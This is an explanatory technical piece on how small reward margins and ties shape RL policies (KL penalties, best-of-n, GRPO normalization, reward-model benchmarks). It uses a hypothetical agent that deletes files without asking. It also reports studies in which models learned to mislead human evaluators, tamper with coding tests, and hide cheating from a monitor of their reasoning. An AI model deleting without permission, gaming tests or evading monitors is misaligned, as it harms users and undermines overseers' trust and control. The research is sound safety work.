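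This tie-break can fail when the network can't represent the best policy exactly. Training then selects among imperfect policies, and a small difference in pass rate can outweigh a large change in behavior. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One candidate policy passes 93% of the time and stays close to the reference mix of passing outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but uses one passing output for 88% of its answers. With these numbers, the second policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

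The same could happen to the disk-space agent. Suppose the network can pass 98% of the time when it nearly always deletes without asking, but only 93% of the time when it keeps the reference policy's mix of asking and deleting. With a weak enough penalty, training would favor deleting without asking, even though both behaviors earn the same reward when they succeed.

### The entropy bound and its cost

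Entropy regularization also softens the choice. It gives the policy a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, scaled by a temperature α. In a one-step choice, this is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every action equal probability. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/α), where the value includes future entropy bonuses.

Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, then in any state

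change in policy ≤ ε × 1 / (2α(1 − γ)).

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) on the right comes from the bound on values, and 1/(2α) comes from how steeply probabilities respond to values. The bound is almost exact for a one-step choice between two nearly tied actions. If the two scores move by ε in opposite directions, the margin changes by 2ε. The slope of the probability with respect to the margin is about 1/(4α) near a tie, so the probability changes by about ε/(2α).

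The bound is informative only when it is less than 1, since no probability can change by more than that. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it limits the change to ten percentage points in a one-step task. With the same α and ε but γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 10, and the rewards would have to move by less than 0.001 for it to be informative. In long tasks, a policy can satisfy Xu's theorem and still be very sensitive to errors of a realistic size.

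Xu's own training runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The one-step bound has the same form for a KL penalty, and at that strength it becomes uninformative once scores move by 0.002. (The runs also rescaled rewards within groups of samples, so this change is not in the reward model's original units.)

Earlier work supports the idea that regularization protects against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that regularizing a policy protects it against the worst reward change within a limited set, but not against changes outside that set. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) describes experiments in which simulated robots learned from deliberately altered rewards and were then tested on the true ones. On a running task, an agent trained with some entropy regularization did better than one trained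 without it, but too much regularization made performance worse.

Xu describes the drawback as less decisive behavior. The policy gives up some reward by spreading probability over several options, and it may give substantial probability to subtly wrong content that scores almost as well as the best answer. In the disk-space example, the agent deletes without asking 12% of the time even when the margin has the right sign and the retrained reward models cause no problems.

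Softening also doesn't reduce the average number of mistakes in this example. With a margin centered on 0.10 and reward noise of 0.15, an agent that always follows the higher score deletes at once in about 25% of retrainings. With β = 0.05 and equal reference odds, the agent deletes at once about 28% of the time, averaged over retrainings. The penalty makes extreme results less common, but it adds mistakes in the retrainings where the reward model ranked the actions correctly.

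A better reference policy helps much more. With the same β and reward noise, if that policy already asked first 90% of the time, the average probability of deleting at once would fall to about 11%.

### Best-of-n keeps the cliff

Best-of-n responds only to the order of the scores, so its choice does not shift gradually as the gap between them changes. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case with two equally likely outputs. The method returns the lower-scoring output only if all n samples are that output, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it returns the higher-scoring one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

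If the margin changes sign, the two probabilities swap. With four samples, the agent goes from asking first 94% of the time to 6% of the time, and with sixteen, from practically always to practically never. Extra samples normally help the method find high-scoring outputs, but here they also increase the effect of a small scoring error.

The table compares the methods when the reference policy is equally likely to choose either behavior. Each entry is the probability that the agent asks first.

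| Method | m = 0.10 | m = 0.01 | m = −0.01 | m = −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the higher score | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-of-4 | 94% | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| Best-of-16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 45% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 88% | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |

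Changing the reward margin from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the result under best-of-n, but under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 it changes the probability of each behavior by only ten percentage points. A very strong penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy regardless of the learned reward, so the stability it provides is unhelpful.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) combines the two approaches by drawing n outputs and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the exact solution under a KL penalty with β = λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

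With λ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.10, soft best-of-2 has a 69% chance of asking first, compared with 75% for ordinary best-of-2. As n grows, the soft version levels off at 88% while the ordinary version approaches 100%. A developer can therefore draw more samples without making the switch in behavior sharper, but the soft version will sometimes return an output that it has correctly scored as worse.

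### How much the theory explains

Xu's theorem about jumps concerns exact ties, which are common with pass/fail rewards but rare when a reward model gives each output a real number. Even two equally good summaries will normally get slightly different scores.

For learned rewards, then, near-ties and the gap rule matter most in practice. At a margin of 0.10, the policy is continuous, since a small enough change in reward leaves the best action the same. But the rewards from two training runs may differ by much more than that small change. The continuity theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the policy will be stable across runs, because it doesn't specify how large a change the policy can withstand.

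The theorem also doesn't separate important jumps from trivial ones. Xu measures a jump by which actions the policy takes and how much probability moves between them. By that measure, switching from "big" to "large" counts as much as switching from asking permission to deleting files. Xu notes that language often allows several equally good continuations, which implies that many jumps will be harmless.

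Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested what happens when a reward margin changes sign. They trained a small language model to write Python programs and corrupted the pass/fail grades. The average reward margin between a correct and an incorrect program, J, is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of incorrect programs that pass. Accuracy on held-out problems rose during training when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

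In the mathematical model, the sign of J decides whether correct or incorrect answers eventually take over, and its size affects only the speed. This supports the claim that a weak but consistent preference can determine the outcome of long training. But in the model, two runs with J just above and just below zero would still be similar after a fixed number of updates. The experiment also corrupted the grades across the whole task, so it doesn't directly test a single near-tie in an otherwise reliable reward.

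The theory is less convincing as an explanation of failures in existing systems. Xu cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which studied question answering and programming. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks. The rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% for question answering and 18.3% for programming.

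This result could occur without a near-tie, although Xu interprets it as a possible jump from a truthful style to a persuasive one. If the judges reliably prefer persuasive wrong answers, the reward model can learn to score those answers much higher, and ordinary training will gradually move the policy toward them. To support the tie explanation, researchers would have to show that the truthful and persuasive answers had nearly equal rewards and that a small change in the reward model reversed the result.

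A similar doubt applies to models that cheated on coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether tests passed, the models learned to tamper with the tests. Researchers then penalized cheating that a monitor could detect in the models' written reasoning, and the models learned to cheat without revealing it there. Xu reads this as an abrupt shift between strategies with nearly equal rewards, but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Penalizing visible cheating gives hidden cheating an advantage equal to the penalty. If the penalty was large, any theory of reward maximization would predict a large change in behavior.

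Xu also writes that the direction of a change in reward matters more than its scale. This is true at an exact tie, where any bonus is enough to break it. Away from a tie, scale is essential, because under the gap rule a change that is too small can't reverse the order.

In another of Xu's cases, a tie probably existed but doesn't explain the whole result. Training on math problems raised one model's accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The reward covered only correctness, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not it followed the instructions. But under the KL formula, equal rewards leave the odds between two outputs unchanged, so something else must have pushed instruction-following down. Answers that broke the instructions, for instance by running too long, may have been correct more often.

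Large losses can also occur without a tie, when the reward model learned from the wrong examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* summarizes a mathematical analysis of when training data guarantee that optimizing a learned reward gives good results under the true reward. Many realistic kinds of data don't guarantee this. A reward model may fit its training comparisons well and still strongly favor bad behavior that those comparisons rarely covered.

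Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical tests. Some of the evidence comes from changing the mix of training data, which Xu concedes may have changed the reward a lot. Xu's own experiments test the theory more closely because they alter the reward model only slightly, but they compare only a few training runs.

The theorems describe optimal policies, which real training may never reach. Training algorithms estimate the direction of improvement from small batches of samples, which adds noise even when the reward model is fixed. Xu suggests that this noise could push a policy back and forth between nearly tied behaviors, but the theorems don't cover that effect.

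## How training algorithms treat small reward gaps

Training a KL-penalized policy until it settles adds m/β to the log odds. A real run may stop well before that, and the training algorithm affects how far a small margin has moved the policy by then.

### Small gaps compound

The easiest case to calculate is natural policy gradient, a method that limits each training step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how much it changes the network's weights. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the policy can adjust the probability of each output separately. A step of size η then gives

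log π_new(y) = log π_old(y) + η r(y) + constant.

The log odds of A over B therefore change by ηm at every step and by ηmt after t steps, so the odds grow exponentially. The table shows the probability that an agent asks before deleting files, if it starts out equally likely to ask first or to delete them at once, with η = 0.1.

| Steps | m = 0.10 | m = 0.01 | m = −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 52% | 27% |
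| 500 | 99% | 62% | 1% |
| 2,000 | practically 100% | 88% | practically 0% |

Without a KL penalty, a reward margin of 0.01 leads to the same policy as a margin of 0.10, but training takes ten times as long. Any nonzero margin, however small, determines the outcome if the run is long enough. Stopping after t steps gives the same policy as the exact KL-penalized solution with penalty coefficient β = 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate, so doubling the length of a run has the same effect as halving the penalty.

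A penalty slows this growth more as the policy moves further from the reference. Each step then adds η(m − βd) to the log odds, where d is the change so far. d reaches about 63% of its limit after 1/(ηβ) steps, which is 10,000 steps when η = 0.1 and β = 0.001. After 500 steps, a margin of 0.10 has moved the log odds by 4.9, compared with 5 without a penalty and 100 in the limit. In a run of that length, the weak penalty has little effect, and the policy depends mostly on when training stops.

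Under ordinary policy gradient, which measures steps in the network's weights, the push on the log odds of asking first is proportional to p(1 − p)m, where p is the probability of asking first and m is the reward gap. The push is weak when p is small because a policy learns little about a behavior it rarely tries. At p = 1% it is about a twenty-fifth as strong as at 50%. An agent that starts at 1% therefore needs about 17 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 20%, compared with only 3.3 times as long under natural policy gradient. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this kind of "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the starting policy strongly influences what reinforcement learning later amplifies.

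### Dividing by the group's spread

In these calculations a smaller margin always means a smaller push. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models, breaks that link. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, scores them, and gives each one a group-normalized advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and outputs with negative advantages less probable. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 and 1.23. Their mean is 1.215 and their standard deviation is 0.0112. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing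 by zero, but a constant of 0.000001 makes no practical difference here.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, with only two outputs per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards keeps only the sign of the reward gap. Larger groups can behave the same way. If four of eight agents ask before deleting, four delete without asking, and nothing else affects the score, asking gets an advantage of 1 and deleting gets −1, whether the margin in favor of asking is 0.10 or 0.0001. If the margin is exactly zero, all the advantages are zero.

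GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which can bring back the abrupt switch between near-tied behaviors that a KL penalty is meant to smooth. The penalty is usually a separate term, applied after the rewards are normalized. In groups of eight where only the two near-tied behaviors affect the score, any positive margin between them then acts like a margin of about 1.9 to 2.6. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the log odds would eventually shift by at least 37. Without the division, a margin of 0.01 would shift them by only 0.2.

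Outputs usually differ in other ways too, such as length, tone and how well they do the rest of the task. These differences increase the standard deviation of the rewards and so reduce the influence of a near-tie. A single extreme reward can almost eliminate that influence. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G outputs can exceed √(G − 1), and that as one reward becomes more extreme, the advantages of all the others converge. If the fourth reward in the earlier example is 3.23 instead of 1.23, the other three outputs get advantages of −0.59, −0.58 and −0.57. The gap between neighboring advantages shrinks nearly eightyfold, although those three outputs have the same rewards as before.

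### Illusory advantage in image generation

Image generators trained with GRPO may already suffer from this amplification. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note that reward models often give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores then turns negligible differences into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". They show that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the size of the training update is inversely proportional to that standard deviation.

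One study trained an open image model, FLUX.1-dev, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With the reward model HPSv2, scores kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160 as the colors became badly oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its images deteriorated sooner, as expected if clustering contributes to the failure. But the two reward models also have different biases, so this comparison can't show that clustering caused the earlier failure.

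Pref-GRPO addresses small reward gaps by comparing every pair of images in a group and using each image's win rate as its reward. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, where another AI model checked whether images matched their descriptions, the original model scored 61.3. Training on HPSv2 scores lowered this to 58.8, training on UnifiedReward scores raised it to 63.6, and training on pairwise win rates raised it to 69.5. The method still reached 67.9 with 10% of the comparisons randomly reversed. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3.

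Pref-GRPO also used a different reward model, one built to compare images, so Wang and colleagues ran a control that kept the UnifiedReward scores but converted them into win rates. The benchmark score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3, so most of Pref-GRPO's improvement on the benchmark came from the new reward model. But the drift toward dark images became much weaker, which suggests that the form of the reward affects reward hacking.

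Smaller advantages may not explain this improvement, because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. The four rewards from 1.20 to 1.23 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again ±1.34 and ±0.45. Win rates do remove the incentive to win by a large margin, so an image much darker than its rivals gets no extra credit for the size of the difference. In a group of eight, the top image's advantage can reach 2.65 when computed from scores, but only 1.53 when computed from ranks.

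Win rates can even make a near-tie more influential. When one reward is 3.23, the other three outputs have almost equal advantages under ordinary GRPO, but with win rates their advantages are −1.34, −0.45 and 0.45. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so no policy can improve it, but Gao and colleagues show that GRPO keeps rewarding outputs for beating others in their group. GRPO stops doing this for equally good outputs only if the comparison allows ties, for instance by rounding the rewards first.

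### Noisy rewards

A more direct solution is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as a true value plus random error. The variance of the rewards in a group is then approximately the sum of the variances of the true values and the errors. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same total variance, whether it comes from differences in true value or from error.

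If the true values in one group of outputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors have one of 0.05, about 96% of the variance in the group's rewards is noise. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change that share, but it gives the group as much influence on training as a group whose outputs really differ. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, a group with a standard deviation of 1 produces advantages about 20 times as large as those of the noisy group.

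Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with rewards from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers. On creative writing prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. The number of meaningfully different answers in a sample also increased, from 2.08 to 2.28. The model had produced 5.28 before this training, so removing the division recovered only a small part of the lost variety.

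The researchers then repeated the ablation with their own method, which multiplies the quality reward by a measure of how much an answer differs from the rest of its group. Removing the division raised the number of different answers from 3.35 to 5.49 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 51.6% to 55.2%. The ArenaHard result fell by 0.9 points, well within its uncertainty.

On math problems with pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rewards having no noise. The scale of the rewards also limits how much the division can amplify gaps between them. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one passes and 0.50 if four pass, so the division changes the relative weight of these two groups by a factor of only 1.5. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero with or without the division.

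Reward model errors specific to particular outputs tend to cancel over thousands of samples, but errors about a near-tie aren't always independent. For example, a retrained reward model may score deleting immediately slightly above asking first in most transcripts. This consistent error doesn't cancel, and it compounds during training just as a real preference would.

### Small bonuses at full strength

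Developers often add a small secondary reward to a main one, for example to favor shorter answers among correct ones. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) shows why, under GRPO, giving the secondary reward a small weight can fail to keep its influence small.

They trained a small language model on 30 competition math problems without giving it the answers. For each problem the model wrote eight solutions, and the most common final answer served as the correct one. A solution earned 1 if it agreed with the majority and −1 if it didn't. Among the agreeing solutions, a secondary score b favored some over others, based on how confident the model was or how its uncertainty varied through the text. The full reward was

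R = ±1 + λb, with λ = 0.1 and b between −0.5 and 0.5.

The secondary score could therefore change a reward by at most 0.05, which was never enough to lift a disagreeing solution above an agreeing one. But when all eight solutions agree, each reward is 1 + λb. Subtracting the group mean leaves λ(b − mean of b), and the standard deviation of the rewards is λ times the standard deviation of b, written s_b. With ε as the small constant that prevents division by zero,

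advantage = λ(b − mean of b) / (λs_b + ε) = (b − mean of b) / (s_b + ε/λ).

If ε/λ is tiny compared with s_b, the weight λ cancels and the secondary score has its full effect. Gwak and Ritter used ε = 0.000001. With that value and four scores of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the advantages by less than half a percent. Halving them would require a λ of about four millionths. If some solutions disagree with the majority, the main reward adds to the standard deviation, so λ generally doesn't cancel.

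A small speed bonus could become the main thing the disk-space agent learns from. Suppose the agent earns 1 for freeing enough space and 0 otherwise, plus 0.01 for finishing quickly, which it manages only when it deletes without asking. If half the attempts in a group fail, a successful attempt with the bonus has an advantage only 0.02 higher than one without it. The difference grows to 2 if every attempt succeeds and half earn the bonus. In a group of eight, all attempts succeed 0.4% of the time when the agent's success rate is 50%, and 66% of the time when it is 95%, so the bonus gains influence as the agent improves.

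The effect is useful when the secondary score reflects something worth learning. The secondary score based on how uncertainty varied raised average accuracy on four math and science benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over majority agreement alone. Gwak and Ritter also trained with random secondary scores as a control, but note that these don't exactly match the spread of the real ones. They suggest a stricter test that shuffles the real scores among the agreeing solutions, which would keep the sizes of the advantages the same and remove only the connection between score and solution.

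### When a small gap stalls learning

Keeping the original scale of the rewards can slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if reward variance is low, meaning that the outputs the policy is likely to produce get similar scores. The policy gradient is then close to zero.

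By their first theorem, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. With two behaviors of probability p and 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p)m², where m is the reward margin between them. Reducing the margin from 0.10 to 0.01 cuts the variance a hundredfold and raises the theorem's minimum training time by a factor of 4.6. The direct calculation for two behaviors gives a factor of ten.

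The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving the true reward than a model that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model can still work well for training if it scores one good output far above everything else. Razin and colleagues prove this for policies that can adjust each output's probability separately and that follow exact gradients, neither of which is true of a real language model. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the main conclusion. In some cases, training on a learned reward with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

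Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If an agent asks before acting only 1% of the time, the choice between asking and not asking adds little variance. Training with the same reward model may therefore lead one agent to ask more often but barely affect another that rarely asks to begin with.

Training on a low-variance reward is slow under algorithms that preserve the size of reward differences, while illusory advantage arises under algorithms that divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The table compares the two kinds of algorithm for a large group in which half the outputs ask before deleting and half delete at once. Each entry is the difference in advantage between the two behaviors.

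| Margin | Standard deviation from other differences | Subtract the mean only | Also divide by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward, a small reward gap changes behavior slowly. An agent that already asks before deleting will mostly keep doing so if a retrained reward model slightly favors deletion. But an agent that usually deletes at once will also be slow to learn to ask, even if the reward model correctly favors asking. Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up both changes when the outputs otherwise differ little in reward.

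Other parts of training weaken this contrast. Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so shrinking every reward by the same factor has little effect. But a prompt with unusually close rewards still has less influence than others unless the algorithm normalizes each group. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in practice for GRPO, and the scale of the rewards alone can't explain this. One possible reason is that a low-variance reward may distinguish only rare outputs. Most groups would then contain none of these outputs, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would amplify the minor differences that remain.

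### How quickly a favored trait spreads

Researchers have recently begun to measure these dynamics in language models, often with tools from evolutionary biology. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about how misaligned traits spread with testable quantities.

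*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO that is closer to a rate of change. In each batch, a behavior gains log weight in proportion to its share of the samples, p, times its average advantage. If its rewards are g within-group standard deviations above the alternatives, its average advantage is g(1 − p), so the gain is proportional to p(1 − p)g. This is the ordinary policy gradient result with g in place of m. The developers found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but some behaviors changed greatly. Including the behavior's reward advantage made the prediction more accurate. They compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

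Such predictions become less reliable if the advantage changes during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into selection and changes in the trait itself between generations. The selection part depends on how strongly the trait covaries with reward. The researchers trained a model on school math problems with GRPO and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but features differed in how far they moved and by what path, partly because the correlation can change as the model learns.

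Training can also amplify a trait that is only slightly useful on each of many tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking, or reasoning about what will score well instead of just doing the task, can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Training can reinforce a general habit on every task, but it reinforces a task-specific trick only when that task comes up. By the same logic, a reward that favors acting without permission on hundreds of different tasks could establish that habit even if the margin on each task looked negligible.

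## Measuring reward margins

Before training a policy, a developer can look for near-ties by scoring a desired and an undesired output with the reward model and subtracting one score from the other. But a raw margin of, say, 0.10 means little without something to compare it with.

### Choosing a unit

The scale of a reward margin depends partly on how the model was trained. In theory, the margin in any Bradley-Terry reward model is the log odds that a judge will prefer the desired behavior, so 0.10 should always mean the same thing. But most datasets have one comparison per pair, and if the network can fit that comparison, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move further apart. A longer run or a larger network can then produce bigger margins from the same data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on four public datasets and got average margins of 8.8 to 11.3. A margin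 of 10, read as log odds, means that 99.995% of judges would agree, yet the models picked the preferred response in only 74% to 82% of test pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares how different models score the same texts. Because the models score on different scales, it converts the scores to ranks, which removes the differences in scale but also the margins. To keep the margins, a developer can instead divide each one by another quantity on the same model's scale.

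One option is to divide the margin, m, by the spread, s, the standard deviation of the rewards for outputs sampled from the same prompt. If s is 0.5 for the disk-space request, the margin of 0.10 gives a ratio of 0.2, which stays the same if every reward is multiplied by ten. The ratio m/s is also the difference in group-normalized advantage between the two behaviors, so it shows how strongly GRPO will push the agent toward asking first.

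Like those advantages, the ratio depends heavily on which outputs are in the sample. A few incoherent outputs can make it very small, and a sample with only the two behaviors can make a near-tie look like a clear preference. The ratio also changes during training as the policy produces different outputs.

Dividing every margin by the same average spread avoids dividing by a tiny number. But the developer has to measure the spread within each prompt before averaging, because each prompt's rewards include their own arbitrary constant. Suppose the standard deviation of rewards is 0.5 within prompts, and the standard deviation of the prompt averages is 2. Pooling all the rewards gives a spread of about 2.06, which makes every margin look about a quarter of its correct size.

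The other option is to divide the margin by the reward noise σ. With the earlier σ of 0.15, the disk-space margin is 0.67 times the noise, and about a quarter of retrained models would reverse the order. Estimating σ requires several reward models, which may differ in scale, so the developer should first divide each model's margins by its average within-prompt spread.

Even when m/σ is large, the resulting preference can be weak. If the margin is 0.01 and the noise is 0.001, retraining will almost never reverse the order. Yet with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, that margin only moves an evenly split policy to asking first 55% of the time. m/β is a better measure of the preference's strength, since it is the change in log odds that full training would produce.

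| Measure | Disk-space pair | Useful for predicting | Doesn't account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/s | 0.2 | How strongly GRPO favors asking first | Reward noise, or which outputs happened to be in the sample |
| m/σ | 0.67 | How often retraining reverses the order | Errors shared by all the reward models, or how far training moves the policy |
| m/β | 2 | How far a KL-penalized policy eventually moves | Reward noise |

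None of these ratios contains the true gap Δ, so a developer can't use them to tell a serious choice from a trivial one.

### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better output higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a change from −0.001 to 0.001 turns a full failure into a full success.

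On the 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model has to score one appropriate response, often a refusal, above three inappropriate ones. The leading models in the paper by Malik and colleagues did this on 88% to 97% of the prompts. A score of 97% means about 14 mistakes, but it doesn't show how many of the roughly 436 successes were narrow. If a model's margin on a prompt would vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the model has a 63% chance of passing. A developer who tests only one model will usually see a success and have no reason to look further.

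Reward models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly, as did the summarization models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different seeds.

Accuracy is more useful for predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers than for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on several standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used algorithm, the benchmark was mainly useful for identifying the worst ones. Models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly produced similarly good policies, unless the reward model and the policy had different origins or mismatched training prompts. Margins may explain the difference, since only reinforcement learning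 responds to their size, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

Pukdee and colleagues derived a lower limit on accuracy that shows how margins matter. They assume that some target score generated the comparisons, and ask how often a learned reward puts two responses in the same order as the target. If the error in a pair's margin is smaller than the target margin, the order can't change. So for any threshold k, the learned order is right whenever the target margin is at least k and the error is less than k. The share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k², which gives

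accuracy ≥ share of pairs with a target margin of at least k − (mean squared error / k²).

Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01 and 90% of pairs have a target margin of at least 0.5. Accuracy is then at least 90% − 4% = 86%. If all the target margins were half as large and the error stayed the same, 90% of pairs would have a margin of at least 0.25, and the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 90% − 16% = 74%.

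A trained model's average margin is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. Among the four datasets, HH-RLHF gave an average margin of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%, while SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, gave a smaller margin of 8.8 but a higher accuracy of 78.4%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to coverage, meaning that the SHP comparisons gave the model more information about the kinds of differences found in the test pairs.

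### Equalizing the margins

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins directly, using synthetic data with known target scores. They created 16 items, each a random list of 128 numbers, and used a small neural network to give every pair of items a similarity score between −1 and 1. Each item in turn served as the prompt, with all 16 items as possible responses.

They then made a second set of scores with the same order but equal gaps. For each prompt, they sorted the responses from worst to best and replaced each score with

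−1 + 2 × rank / 16.

The new scores run from −0.875 to 1 in steps of 0.125, whereas some of the original scores were much closer together. The researchers generated comparisons from both sets of scores, trained identical networks on them with five seeds each, and measured how often the networks ordered two responses correctly.

Training the networks on equal gaps raised accuracy most when there were few comparisons and on the pairs whose original scores had been closest. On the closest 10% and 30% of pairs, these networks needed much less data to reach the same accuracy.

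This is probably because small margins take many judgments to detect. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, detecting a gap of 0.125 takes about 1,000 independent judgments of the same pair, and detecting a gap of 0.0125 takes about 100,000.

In another experiment, the researchers multiplied all the target scores by a constant and chose which responses to compare so as to improve coverage. Better coverage raised accuracy when the margins were large. When the margins were very small, no choice of comparisons compensated for this.

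The equal spacing may also have increased the average gap, so the benefit may not come only from separating the closest pairs. Developers can't copy the method directly, because they would need to know the target scores and can't choose how often real judges prefer one response to another. Equal spacing also discards any information about importance that the original gaps contained.

### The Ties test in RewardBench 2

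When a prompt has several correct answers, a good reward model should have small margins between those answers and large margins between correct and incorrect ones. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for both. It has 102 such prompts, which the researchers wrote with help from AI models. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. According to Ai2, the research institute that developed the benchmark, a single prompt can have more than 20 answers to score.

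The score for the subset combines two criteria. Every correct answer has to score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers has to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers red, green and violet scores of 5.0, 3.5 and 2.5, and the wrong answer, brown, 2.0. It meets the first criterion because violet beats brown by 0.5, but fails the second because that gap is smaller than the 2.5 between red and violet. Training on these rewards would push the policy toward always answering "red" more strongly than from brown to violet.

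The second criterion doesn't require retraining, and the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it because it compares two gaps from the same model. The spread among correct answers is a rough guide to how much the reward responds to things that don't matter, but it isn't the same as reward noise. For example, a model that scores red higher after every retraining has a wide spread but a very stable order.

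Among the 21 leading models listed by Malik and colleagues, scores on Ties range from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100. LMUnit, a language model judge from Contextual AI, scored highest, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored lowest. The model with the best overall average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2. A smaller model in the same family scored 96.6 at telling relevant answers from irrelevant ones but only 67.4 on Ties. These results are for 2025 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that its scores still distinguish between good models.

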